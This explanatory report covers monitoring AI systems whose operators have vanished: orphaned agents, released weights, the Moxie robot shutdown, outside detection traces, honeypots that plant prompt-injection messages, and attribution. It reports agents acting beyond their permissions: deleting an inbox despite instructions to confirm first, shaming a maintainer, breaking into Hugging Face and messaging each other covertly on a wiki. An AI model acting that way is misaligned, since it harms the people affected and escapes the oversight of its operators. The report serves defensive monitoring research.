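# Monitoring AI systems after release when no active operator remains

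## How an AI system loses its operator

Monitoring after release means measuring how an AI system behaves once people are using it. Nearly all of it depends on a person or company that runs the system, keeps its records, receives the warnings and can turn it off. A system can lose this operator and keep running, for example when employees leave, a company runs out of money or an owner dies. If thousands of people have downloaded a model, their copies stay on their disks whatever its publisher does next. Monitoring then raises the technical problem of what an outsider could measure, and the legal and organisational problems of who may act on the measurements and who pays for years of monitoring.

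A model is the core of an AI system. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A developer sets the weights by training the model and stores them in a file, which does nothing until somebody loads it on a computer and runs it. An agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, such as reading mail, querying a database or placing an order. To do this, it needs somewhere to run and credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that other systems accept.

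The operator is the person or organisation that runs an AI system, watches it and can stop it. (The European Union's AI Act uses the word more widely and includes importers and distributors.) A system has no operator if it still runs, or somebody could still start it, and nobody both watches it and can stop it. A security researcher who notices a stray agent but cannot halt it is not its operator, and neither is a cloud company that could cut it off but does not know it is there.

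### The routes

In the most ordinary case, an employee builds an agent, connects it to the customer database and then leaves for another job. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), most firms handle agents as service accounts, which are logins that belong to programs instead of people. Developers create the credentials, write them into configuration files, attach standing permissions and never review them. An agent is riskier than the usual service account because it chooses its actions while running, from inputs the developer never saw, and can delegate to other agents.

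When an employee leaves, a firm can cut off most of their access with one switch in its login system. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* describes why this fails for agents. An agent may share a token with other automations, and when it is retired nobody can tell which permissions belong to which program. Deleting the agent from its dashboard leaves the token working. The columnist works at Sprinto, which sells compliance software, and so has an interest in making the problem sound urgent, but *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) also warns that a firm that fails to remove a retired agent's identity leaves behind a lasting backdoor and privileges with no owner. A dormant agent is one that has not run for a stated period but can still start and still holds working access.

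Models whose weights are published for anyone to copy lose their operator differently, because they never had a single one. Whoever downloads and runs a copy operates that copy. The publisher may still take reports of flaws and issue corrected versions, but it can stop doing so without any announcement. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with over 250 participants. One participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The report also cites literature saying that reviewing how other people use a published model takes continuing resources, which is another reason the work is neglected. A publisher short of money can drop that work long before it closes, and outsiders can hardly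 tell which has happened.

An AI system can also lose its operator when the company that makes it fails. Embodied sold Moxie, a talking robot for children aged 5 to 10, for $799. In December 2024, the company announced that it was closing after an investor withdrew at the last minute. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) explained that all of Moxie's abilities required a constant connection to an AI system in the cloud. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told parents that service would probably stop within days, that no staff would remain to answer questions, and that the robot could not work offline because its cloud functions "cannot be replicated locally". If that last claim had been right, Moxie would have stopped working when its operator disappeared, leaving no system to monitor.

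In its *OpenMoxie Release*, Embodied gave owners of its Moxie robot software for running it from a home computer, provided that they first downloaded a final update. The company planned to shut down its cloud servers by January 30, 2025. It offered no support or patches and made each owner fully responsible for operating the robot lawfully. A second company, Moxie Robots, then acquired the rights, told customers that it had received none of their old data, and relaunched the product in 2025. Inc. Russia reports that this company later closed too and advised users to delete their data and move to OpenMoxie.

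Robots that missed the update and found no new host stopped working, while others still run in family homes with a parent in charge. It is unclear how many robots are in each group. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* supposes that many owners missed the update window or could not manage the installation, which is plausible but a guess. *Rip Moxie* (Jonas, Tanaka and Su, 2026) analysed the company's public messages and users' online reactions, and found that the emotional, technical and communicative burdens of the shutdown fell on parents. In the terms used above, the parent has become the operator. The parent can switch the robot off, but has no security patches to install and no maker to call if it starts behaving oddly. A toy is a relatively mild danger, but the maker's account of what would survive the company proved wrong within about two months, and there is no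 obvious reason to trust such accounts more when the product is more dangerous.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) treats the last two routes together, which involve money and ownership. An agent can hold its own wallet on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of independent computers keep synchronized without a central owner, and pay for its computing from what it earns. It can also keep its keys inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a processor that even the person who deployed the agent cannot read. Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, runs agents of this type, which hold wallets and social-media accounts, issue tokens to raise funds and start successor agents. An agent that keeps itself running in this way without ongoing human participation is called a self-sovereign agent.

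Such an agent can lose its owner without any visible event. The owner may die or lose the keys, or may be a group that governs its shared funds by online vote and whose members stop voting. The agent keeps running on the money in its wallet. When the money runs out, the agent stops, but anyone can restart it by sending funds to the wallet, perhaps decades later. Hu and Fangting expect the behaviour of such agents to drift, because nobody is left to notice or correct changes and the market rewards whatever keeps the agent solvent.

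Spore.fun is real, but the agent that outlives its owner and turns to crime comes from a work of speculative design, built around a fictional inheritance standard dated 2035. I would also discount the claim that nobody can shut such an agent down, because Hu and Fangting give exceptions. Issuers of digital currency can freeze funds, services can refuse to deal with the agent, and in 2016 the participants in one blockchain halted a rogue contract, though this led to a contested split of the whole network. Stopping such an agent therefore looks possible, but slow, expensive and dependent on the cooperation of many people.

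### Absent, unknown or powerless

These situations call for different responses, but they can look identical from the outside because in each case a system is doing something it should not and no one steps in.

Sometimes an AI system has no operator left because the company has dissolved, as Embodied did, or because the agent's owner has died. Trying to contact the operator then achieves nothing. The practical options are to find a steward to take over monitoring or to cut off what the system needs to run.

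Sometimes an AI system has an operator, but nobody can say who it is. Someone may run a copy of published weights on a rented server under a false name, or an agent inside a firm may belong to a department that doesn't claim it. The first step is to identify the operator, because shutting the system down before then can disrupt work that depends on it. In an example from Help Net Security, an agent keeps a customer record current, and a separate renewal system reads that record every Monday. Someone deletes the agent because it seems useless, and weeks later a customer receives a quote based on stale data.

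An operator can also be present and watching but unable to stop the system. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. By her account, in PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* (2026), she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on. The article's writer noted that Yue had apparently never sent the single word "stop", which is supposed to abort everything, and acknowledged that the story might not be real. If it happened as she described, better monitoring would not have helped, because she could already see what the agent was doing. She needed a stop command that worked from her phone. The publisher of released weights is permanently in this position, since it is known and may want to help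 but cannot recall any copy.

The right response depends on whether the operator is absent, unknown or powerless. Treating an unknown operator as absent may result in shutting down somebody's working business. If the operator is powerless rather than absent, appointing a replacement doesn't help, because the replacement will be just as powerless.

### What the operator was supplying

Logs are the most obvious loss. To explain later why an agent did something, an investigator needs to know which model and instructions ran that day, what data the agent saw and which tools it called. If anyone has that record, the operator does. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier even for companies that are still operating.

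A baseline describes how a system behaves when nothing is wrong. An agent that sends four hundred messages a night may be malfunctioning or doing its job, and the number alone doesn't show which. Workshop participants wanted firms to set baselines first, then decide how much deviation would trigger a review. If an operator leaves without recording a baseline, an outsider has to reconstruct normal behaviour from what the system was doing when monitoring began, which may already have been abnormal.

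An alarm is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Even though most of the systems they were asking about still had operators, the participants complained that it is often unclear what should happen once someone detects an anomaly. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

The need to pay for a system's running costs is a crude safeguard, because the system stops when the money runs out. Moxie's cloud service shut down this way, without any regulator deciding that it should. An agent in a large firm may keep running because its costs are part of a monthly bill that someone pays without checking each item, and an agent that earns enough to cover its own costs avoids the safeguard entirely.

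Shutting down an agent usually takes several steps. For an agent inside a firm, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes three. Administrators delete the agent's core identity from the central login system, which invalidates the credentials tied to it, then remove the agent from every access list, and then transfer or decommission any resources it owned. They can only begin if someone knows that the agent exists. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) addresses this by having the firm record an owner, an operator, the permitted tools and the logging requirements before it issues any credentials.

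The things an operator provides rarely all fail at once. Yue could see what the system was doing but could not control it. A firm with an orphaned agent still has the logs somewhere and still pays the bill, but the alarms go to the mailbox of someone who has left the firm.

### What remains measurable from outside

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question, but they did not ask which of them an outsider could carry out. The judgements on this in the last two columns of the table below are inferred from what each kind of measurement takes as its input, and are not NIST's findings.

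| Category and guiding question | From outside | What an outsider can still measure | What needs the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended? | Partly | Changes in its answers to a fixed set of questions, if it accepts questions from the public | What its maker intended; the earlier baseline |
| Operations: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Partly | Whether it still responds, how fast and at what hours | Internal logs, faults and costs |
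| Human factors: is it transparent to humans and of high quality? | Hardly | Public complaints; surveys of users who come forward | Who the users are and what passes between them and the system |
| Security: is it secure against attack and misuse? | Partly | Attacks that reach other people's computers; weaknesses visible from the internet | Break-ins to the system itself; misuse in private sessions; the credentials it holds |
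| Compliance: does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Hardly | Breaches that happen in public | Internal documents and data handling |
| Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing? | Partly | Effects on whole populations, through surveys, statistics and incident databases | Records that tie an effect to this particular system |

The "partly" entries apply only if outsiders know about the system and can reach it, and often they don't. Participants in the NIST workshops noted that there is no web standard for discovering which sites use AI or which models they use. Identifiers for agents are not yet standard either. For a copy of released weights on a private computer, most of the third column would be blank. A researcher can download and test the same weights, but this doesn't show what someone else's copy is doing, with which tools or for whom.

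Operational monitoring also serves a different purpose when the operator is gone. A company watches its own system to catch outages, whereas for someone watching an agent whose owner has died, the problem is that it keeps running. Operations and compliance drew a smaller share of attention than other categories, both in the workshops and in the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed. That may be reasonable while operators are around to check their own systems, but it gives outsiders little to borrow when they first need to find out whether a system is still running.

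### Support, deployment and risk end on different dates

Three end dates matter for monitoring a discontinued product, though its maker tends to announce only one. Support ends when nobody fixes faults or answers reports any more. Deployment ends when the system runs for the last time. Risk ends when neither the system nor anything it left behind can do further harm.

Customer support for Moxie ended in December 2024, and Embodied's own deployment ended some weeks later. The robots still running in homes with OpenMoxie have no end date. It is also unresolved what happened to the children's data. Embodied promised to delete it securely if the company dissolved, but also said the data would pass to the new owner if the company was sold. The successor denied having received any. Embodied no longer exists, so parents cannot ask it for proof that the data was deleted.

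For an agent inside a firm, a Help Net Security column proposes comparing when the firm disabled the agent's identity with when anything last acted under it. If the last action came later, the agent is still at work. An agent may also disappear from the inventory months before the firm removes its credentials from the permissions list. The effects of its decisions last even longer. In the column's hypothetical example, an agent spent 18 months helping to decide who qualified for a loan. Two years after its retirement, a rejected applicant's lawyer asks for the reasons, but the logs that held them have expired on schedule.

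The open questions that Rao and colleagues collected include when evaluators should stop re-testing a model, and whether its withdrawal or the arrival of a more powerful model is a good enough reason. If a company has deleted the only copy, it seems sensible to stop testing, though the records may still matter. If the weights were released, withdrawal changes little beyond the publisher's own download page. A more powerful model may well draw users away from an old one, but it does not cancel the credentials that an agent built on the old model still holds.

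## What can be observed without the operator's logs

Without the operator's logs, an outsider has to rely on traces, which are signs of a system's activity that others can observe. Some traces are public, such as a dated change to a web page. Others are in the records of companies the system deals with, and an outsider can see them only if those companies share them.

A hypothetical agent makes the sources easier to compare. A freelance programmer builds it to track prices of second-hand bicycle parts. It runs on a server he rents by the month and calls a model for its reasoning from an inference provider, a company that runs AI models on its own computers and sells access to them. The agent publishes a price list in a public code repository every night, emails offers to sellers, and sends a status report every hour to a domain he registered. A prepaid balance covers the model, and a digital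 currency wallet covers the server. The programmer dies in March. His family has never heard of the agent, and it keeps running.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (June 2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, asked whether outsiders could detect an AI system operating beyond human control. They wrote the study for the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact. They reviewed literature on open-source investigation, cyber threats, AI safety and technology governance, and interviewed 14 unnamed practitioners. They had more dangerous systems in mind than a bicycle-parts agent, but the sources of data are largely the same.

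### Traffic to inference providers

An agent that uses a commercial model sends a request over the internet for each step of its reasoning. Encryption hides the content of the request but not its destination. The agent's computer looks up the provider's address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, and then opens a connection. The hosting company and the network operators along the way can log both the lookup and the connection. The inference provider also has the account and payment details and, unless the customer has switched logging off, the text of every request and answer.

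An analyst can match destinations in the network data against a list of known providers and look for machines whose traffic is unusual in scale or timing. A cybersecurity director whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed called this "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". He reasoned that the most capable models need at least eight to sixteen specialised processors and that a small number of companies run most of them. An agent that depends on such a model therefore has to go through those companies. Bollinger and colleagues adopt his judgement as a main conclusion, although it comes from one person. They also concede that ordinary developers now send these providers so much traffic that volume alone is weak evidence of an agent.

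Bollinger and colleagues write that outsiders can monitor this traffic without privileged access, which is hard to reconcile with their definition of open-source methods, since it excludes tapping a computing provider's traffic. An outside researcher cannot see which addresses someone else's rented server contacts. The inference provider and the hosting company could both see the bicycle agent at work, but its activity looks like any other paying customer's, so neither knows that the customer has died.

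### Hosting and domain records

Some records about servers are public by design. Registering a domain name creates an entry with dates and the registrar, though often without the owner's name. Passive DNS services store past answers from DNS servers, so an analyst can look up where a name pointed last year and which other names led to the same machine. Certificate transparency logs are public lists of the certificates that websites use to encrypt connections.

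Bollinger and colleagues propose searching these records for unexpected external connections, or for copies of an agent on new servers. A second machine that starts responding under a related name would be a lead. They rate this hard for outsiders today but much easier for anyone with a regulator's power to demand data, because the public records cover only part of what network companies can see.

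The programmer's domain name provides a weak heartbeat, a regular signal that a system is running. Many certificates expire after about three months and the server renews them automatically, so each new entry in the public certificate logs shows that a machine is still working at that address. It doesn't show that the agent is working, because the server would renew its certificate even if the agent had crashed. An agent that only makes outgoing calls doesn't need a domain name and may leave nothing in these logs.

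### Payments on public ledgers

A public blockchain records the sending address, receiving address, amount and time of every transfer, and anyone can download it. Analysts group addresses that seem to belong together and match some of them to known businesses. The ledger contains no names and no reasons for payment. An interviewee in *Signals in the Noise* warned that analysts may overestimate what such records reveal about a specific agent.

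The study estimates that a very active agent could produce over 5 million output tokens (fragments of text) a day at a cost of about $75, or about $2,250 a month. That would be a noticeable expense for a private person but an ordinary one for a small software firm. Most firms also pay by card or bank transfer, and banks hold those records. Bollinger and colleagues do not include payments in their list of 12 traces, but name them as a priority for further research.

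Someone who knew the programmer's wallet address could see its monthly payments to the hosting company and estimate from the balance when the money will run out. No other public source provides that date. But nothing on the ledger connects the wallet to an agent, so the observer would have to learn the address elsewhere.

### Public code repositories

Sites such as GitHub record the time, account and content of every change to a public project, and analysts can collect this history automatically. One agent described in the study's interviews made changes for 56 hours without a break, which no person could do. Programmers also publish passwords and log files by accident, and these can reveal what an agent can access or the individual steps it took. One engineer interviewed suggested looking for stylistic habits, such as misplaced emojis in automated system checks, but Bollinger and colleagues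 consider this single anecdote too little evidence to justify sustained work.

This source covers only agents that publish code or data, and it may be shrinking. According to a security engineer, developers increasingly keep AI-modified code out of public projects because they don't trust it enough to publish it under their own names.

The nightly price list is the bicycle agent's clearest public trace. Anyone can check that it appeared last night, though a simple script without any AI could publish it. The list is more informative when compared with other records, and the study recommends building timelines from domain registrations, code changes and incident dates. If the price list, the certificate renewals and the payments all stop, the server is probably gone. If only the price list stops, the agent may have broken down while the server and its stored passwords remain.

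### Transcripts that users post

People who see an AI system do something alarming often post a screenshot. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, collects these posts. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its prototype, which searched the social network X for examples of scheming from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what users or developers intend. The search also covered related behaviour that is only covert or only misaligned.

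The search required a post to mention AI, to contain either a word associated with scheming or an expression of shock, and to include an image or a link to a shared conversation. It returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline cases, then removed clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its images and scored it from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot for which a scheming-related explanation was more plausible than a mundane one, and 895 posts scored 5 or higher. After merging posts about the same event, Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 698 incidents.

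Most of these incidents are modest: 516 scored exactly 5, and only 30 scored 7 or higher. To check the scoring, two people rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77. The model therefore sorts posts about as well as a person does. But the researchers picked the 52 posts by hand, so the test does not measure how many real incidents the search words missed.

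Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first filter grew 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use of agents, changed reporting habits or changes in the agents' behaviour could each explain the rise. They cannot calculate a rate because they do not know how many conversations passed without incident.

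Relying on public posts also skews what the Observatory finds. X attracts technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, so coding agents are probably over-represented and systems in health care, education and government under-represented. Confidentiality may prevent employees from posting. People mostly report dramatic incidents, and the Observatory relies on their accounts for the details. One entry closely resembles Summer Yue's story of the deleted inbox. According to its summary, the agent ignored several "STOP" commands, but PC Gamer's writer doubted that Yue had sent the command in the form that works.

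A system without an operator poses a more basic problem, because this method needs somebody to be reading the conversation. Only people affected by the system's actions can then report them. The Observatory's highest-scoring incident, with an 8, came to light through such a report. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used programming library matplotlib, rejected a change proposed by an agent. The agent then published a blog post shaming him, and he wrote about what had happened. But the evidence that nobody had instructed the agent to behave this way came from its owner, who later released its instructions. If the owner had been dead, we might not know whether somebody had.

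A seller who receives twenty near-identical offers for a bicycle saddle could report the bicycle agent publicly, as Shambaugh did with another agent. The Observatory would find the complaint only if the seller suspected an AI, posted a picture on X and happened to use words the Observatory searches for.

### Incident databases

Incident databases collect reports of harm after the event. The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, which gives each incident a number. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 109 new entries from February to April and noted that some described earlier events. The next instalment counted 148 from May to July, which brought the numbering to 1618. Because incidents can be added months after they happen, the increase doesn't show that more happened between May and July than in the previous three months.

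A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, draws on news articles and lists about 18,712 incidents and hazards. The OECD says that AI generated the explanations of why each event qualifies. The research organisation METR has a much shorter list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which includes 18 cases from its own tests and 24 that a language-model agent found in public documents. The lists differ in length largely because their compilers use different sources and definitions, so neither measures how often AI systems cause harm.

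Incident databases that depend on news coverage miss incidents that are technical or cause little visible damage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected, and that reports can take days or months to appear in these databases. Even so, Bollinger and colleagues value incident reports about agents that run on private machines, because a complaint from someone the agent dealt with may be the only outside record. They add that no government or company has committed to investigating the reports. The bicycle agent would enter a database only after it had done enough harm for someone to write about it.

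### Honeypots and sinkholes

A honeypot is a decoy computer that attracts intruders and records what they do. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) built one to find AI agents that try to break into servers. They adapted Cowrie, an existing program that imitates a server accepting remote logins, and placed copies at 10 internet addresses in various countries. They gave the copies names that suggested sensitive contents and listed them on search engines that hackers use. The honeypot recorded the commands that visitors sent and the time between commands.

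Most visitors to such a machine are simple scripts, and some are people, so Reworr and Volkov needed a way to pick out agents. They hid messages to language models in the login banner, in the output of common commands and in some files. In one message, they ask the model to enter a made-up command before continuing with its task. In another, the command must include the name of the first US president. Fixed scripts cannot follow such instructions, and people need several seconds to read them and type a reply. The agents that Reworr and Volkov tested themselves typically answered within 1.7 seconds.

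A visitor that follows the message and answers quickly is probably an AI agent. Speed alone doesn't distinguish agents from scripts, because most scripts are just as fast. If a visitor complies, the honeypot prompts it to reveal its original instructions, which an outsider otherwise has little chance of seeing. The early trial, which flagged eight possible agents, used a time limit based on GPT-4o. Models that reason at length before answering would need more time, so the limit would have to be measured again for current agents.

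A honeypot records only what connects to it, and this one covered only remote logins on the public internet. The bicycle agent never tries to enter other people's servers, so no honeypot of this kind would record it.

Many programs send reports to, or fetch instructions from, a domain name fixed in their code. If the registration lapses, or a court or registrar transfers the name, a researcher can point it at their own server, called a sinkhole. Surviving copies of the program then connect to the sinkhole, which logs the time, the sender's internet address and whatever the copy transmits. Security researchers use this method to estimate how many computers a piece of malware still infects.

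Internet addresses give an unreliable count of running copies, because fifty computers in one office may share a single address and a laptop that moves around may use several in a week. If the program includes an identifier in each message, counting identifiers is more accurate. Neither method counts copies that are switched off during the count.

Somebody who controlled the address that Moxie robots used to reach Embodied's servers could have used a sinkhole to count the robots still trying to connect. The count would have excluded robots that OpenMoxie had connected to a home computer. If the bicycle agent's domain registration lapsed, a researcher could detect the agent by taking over the name, because its hourly status reports would then arrive at the researcher's server. A sinkhole could not capture the agent's calls to the model, because the inference provider still owns the address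 that receives them.

### Twelve traces and their ratings

Bollinger and colleagues rate 12 traces for feasibility (how practical it is for an analyst to detect the trace today) and value (how much the trace would reveal). They describe the ratings as working assessments based on the literature and the interviews. The last column of the table is an inference about systems without an operator, which the ratings do not cover separately.

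| Trace | Feasibility | Value | If the operator is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of defiant, manipulative or unusually goal-directed behaviour, posted by users | High | High | Only people whom the system contacts can report |
| Output far beyond the task, or great skill spent on a trivial goal | High | High | Output may be visible, but the task is a guess |
| Traffic to inference providers | Medium | High | Remains with providers, hosts and networks |
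| Plausible explanations that conceal what the system is doing | Medium | High | Lost if nobody asks for explanations |
| Unexpected external connections or copies on other servers | Low (high with regulatory access) | High | Remains, but it is unclear what was expected |
| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records that show an institution drifting | High | Medium | Ends if the institution closes |
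| Public code activity, leaked keys and vulnerable components | High | Medium | Remains |
| Reports in incident databases | High | Medium | Remains if somebody notices harm |
| A vendor's security record and supply chain before deployment | Medium | Medium | Old records only |
| Statistical habits, such as preferred domain names and cloud companies | Medium | Medium | Remains |
| Unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium | Visible only where the actions are public |
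| Continuous activity at a non-human pace | Medium | Low | Remains |

Tommy Shaffer Shane, the lead author of the Observatory's report, advised Bollinger and colleagues throughout their research, so the high rating for transcripts is not an independent endorsement of the Observatory.

The study's finding that output is more reliable than timing rests on three interviewees: a cybersecurity professional, a threat modelling researcher and an AI safety researcher. The safety researcher argued that an agent without a deadline might work through a large job in ordinary steps, at a pace that naturally resembles a person's. All three expected output to be more telling. A person who falsifies accounts changes a few figures, but the study suggests that an autonomous system might rewrite the database's whole history.

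These were expectations, and none of the three had a confirmed rogue AI attack to draw on. According to the study, this is also why nobody has validated its framework on real incidents. Volunteers have since found traces of agents on public websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), and such cases might eventually be used to test the framework.

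The preference for output also assumes that the analyst knows the task. The programmer never wrote down how many sellers he wanted the agent to contact, so nobody can tell whether it emails too many. Analysing timing doesn't require knowing the task, so its disadvantage may be smaller for a system without an operator than the interviewees supposed. One interviewee suggested focusing on whether the results are bad, which an outsider can often judge without knowing the task.

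### Four ways of deploying an agent

How much an outsider can observe depends on where the agent and its model run. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish four arrangements and write that outsiders can see less as systems go from cloud-hosted to hybrid to fully local. Their detailed descriptions don't fully fit this order, since they call a cloud-hosted agent "almost entirely opaque" to outside investigators, while a hybrid agent leaves network traces in its normal operation. The number of other companies that hold records does fall as systems become more local.

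A cloud-hosted enterprise agent runs in an environment the firm controls, usually on a cloud company's computers, and calls a commercial model. The model provider logs the calls, and the firm's software records each action in detail. An investigator sees none of these records unless something goes wrong, such as the firm leaving a dashboard open to the internet. If the firm dissolves, the provider and the cloud company may still hold useful records until they delete them.

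Other firms use an agent built into a vendor's commercial product. The vendor may serve hundreds of clients and can compare the agent's behaviour across all of them, while each client sees only a filtered view of its own activity. Outsiders can check the vendor's general security and any list of software components it publishes, which helps before a purchase but shows little about what the agent does later. If the vendor closes, no one has a complete view of the agent's behaviour across clients.

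In a hybrid arrangement, the agent's tools, files and memory are on a machine the operator controls, while a model in the cloud does the reasoning. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works this way, and so does the bicycle agent. The bicycle agent's requests leave the server all day, so the hosting company and the networks can observe them even when nothing has gone wrong.

A fully local agent runs a downloaded model on the operator's own hardware, so it has no inference provider and no outside company can see its reasoning. According to the study, such an agent leaves almost no external traces. The study lists only by-products of particular uses, such as flaws the agent introduces into public code. Several interviewees doubted that local agents are an urgent concern, and one called models on consumer machines costing under $5,000 "really not that smart". This judgement doesn't apply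 to a rented server with eight or more specialised processors, which can run much larger models.

If the programmer had downloaded a model and run it on his rented server, the inference provider would have no record of the agent, but the hosting company would still see a busy machine and a monthly payment. If he had run it on a computer in his flat, the hosting company would have no record either. His internet provider would see some traffic, and his family might notice the electricity bill. In either case, strangers would still see the price list every night, and sellers would still receive the emails.

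## Establishing whether anyone is behind an agent

The bicycle agent publishes its price list every night whether its programmer is alive or dead, so readers cannot tell from the list that the agent has lost its operator. Investigators faced the opposite problem in the best-known cases of 2026. An agent that ignores complaints, breaks a website's rules and names no owner looks abandoned, but it may still have an owner who is asleep, embarrassed or unaware of what it is doing.

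One good piece of evidence can show that an agent has an operator, such as a hosting company's record that someone logged in yesterday and changed the agent's instructions. Showing that it has none takes much more evidence, because an investigator has to find out who used to run the agent, establish that this person or company has died, dissolved or lost access, and rule out that a colleague, heir or buyer has taken over. Until this is done, it is unknown whether the agent has an operator. For the bicycle agent, the investigator has to trace the server to a rental account, the account to the programmer and the programmer to a death record, then ask the hosting company whether anyone has logged in since March.

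In four cases described below, agents acted as if nobody was in charge of them, but an operator eventually turned up each time, so it makes sense to presume that one exists. However, four cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the sample is skewed because a case is usually settled when an operator admits to it. An agent whose owner has died would stay among the many unsolved cases. By September 2026, a volunteer group called the Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, and Axios noted that nobody had yet linked most of the new sites to any company.

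Sometimes a person writes what appears to be an agent's own words. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, posts in which agents seemed to express self-awareness and demand privacy attracted wide attention. iAfrica reported that security researchers later concluded that people were probably behind them.

### From activity to a person

Attribution means establishing which model, host and person or organisation are behind observed activity. The confidence ratings in the table are judgements based on the cases below.

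| Step | Typical evidence | Confidence | Main way to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several traces to one source | Shared phrases, odd names, targets and timing | Moderate | Separate agents with the same model and task look alike |
| Source to an AI agent | Pace, written reasoning, replies to planted text | Moderate to high | A person may be writing some of it |
| Agent to model | Writing and coding style, the name it gives | Low to moderate; higher in tests with known models | Agents often give the wrong name |
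| Agent to host | Internet addresses | High for the company that owns the computers | Anyone can rent them, or relay traffic through them |
| Host to account | Customer, login and payment records | High, if the company checked the customer | Stolen or resold accounts; outsiders can't see the records |
| Account to person or organisation | Contracts, or an admission that fits the other evidence | High | The account holder may not be the one giving instructions |

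Errors compound along the chain. If an investigator takes five steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole chain has only about a 59% chance of being right (0.9⁵). An operator's admission can bypass most of the steps, which is why admissions settled all four cases.

### An anonymous owner

The agent that attacked Matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 left many public traces, but none identified an owner. The owner later wrote anonymously and released the agent's instructions.

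An anonymous statement that includes an agent's instructions is fairly good evidence that the agent had an operator, since a stranger would be unlikely to have them. Its author could strengthen that evidence by posting an agreed phrase from the agent's own account or by stopping the agent on request. The statement is much weaker evidence about what the operator did, because outsiders cannot check whether the published instructions were complete or whether the operator privately told the agent to write the post in question. An anonymous statement also gives an injured party no one to hold responsible.

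### An operator that did not recognise its own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents a security puzzle to solve in isolation. CPO Magazine reports that 1,206 agents reached a hidden message board between 26 June and 13 July, and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it with OpenAI's tests. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates OpenAI's discovery to 19 July, while OpenAI's technical report gives 20 July. Either way, OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible about a week after the attack ended. Willison traces the message board back to about 8 May, more than two months earlier.

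OpenAI had the logs, the staff and the ability to stop the agents, but it wasn't watching them closely enough to know what they were doing. For a time, the agents had an owner but, strictly speaking, no operator. A presumed owner's failure to reply, or even a sincere denial, is therefore poor evidence that an agent has no owner.

An investigation from inside the company can recover far more. METR (2026) examined 7 to 13 July and could quote the agents' written reasoning, which nobody at Hugging Face could have seen. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work. But its report doesn't explain why recognition took a week, because it didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation process.

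Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, then wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said in a post reported by Fortune (2026) that the company refused to answer.

### Messages on a German wiki

A similar case became public on 4 September, when Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported that agents had been leaving messages for one another on DseWiki, a nearly dormant German site for programmers. The four had no particular suspect when they began. Willison recounts that they wanted to know whether other AI agents were active on the internet, and asked a language model to suggest types of site where agents might be able to post.

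Willison's timeline begins on 11 May, when agents made test edits on a practice page, the UseModWiki Sandbox. On 24 May they started posting collections of links to DseWiki. A moderator noticed on 2 June and began cleaning up. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, then stopped on 22 June, except for some final edits on 1 and 2 July. ifun.de's *Ki-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal* puts the total at about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. According to Centrum.cz's *AI Agenti od OpenAI řádili na německé wiki*, other accounts give a lower figure because Reuters counted only the edits on DseWiki, over 15,000, while the researchers' 18,000 covered public wikis more broadly.

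Several clues pointed to OpenAI. Some accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name. Names were an especially poor guide on this wiki because the agents also created an account whose name was almost identical to an administrator's. Centrum.cz reports that 98.5% of the suspicious edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service. Azure was therefore probably the host, but any of its customers could have been the operator.

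Timing provided a better clue. The researchers found visits to the site linked to OpenAI on 21 June, and the agents' activity dropped a day later, so they inferred that OpenAI had noticed and intervened. That inference fits the evidence well, because an operator who discovers a problem would look at the site and then stop the agents. But the moderator was also deleting posts at the time, so the drop alone would not have proved who caused it.

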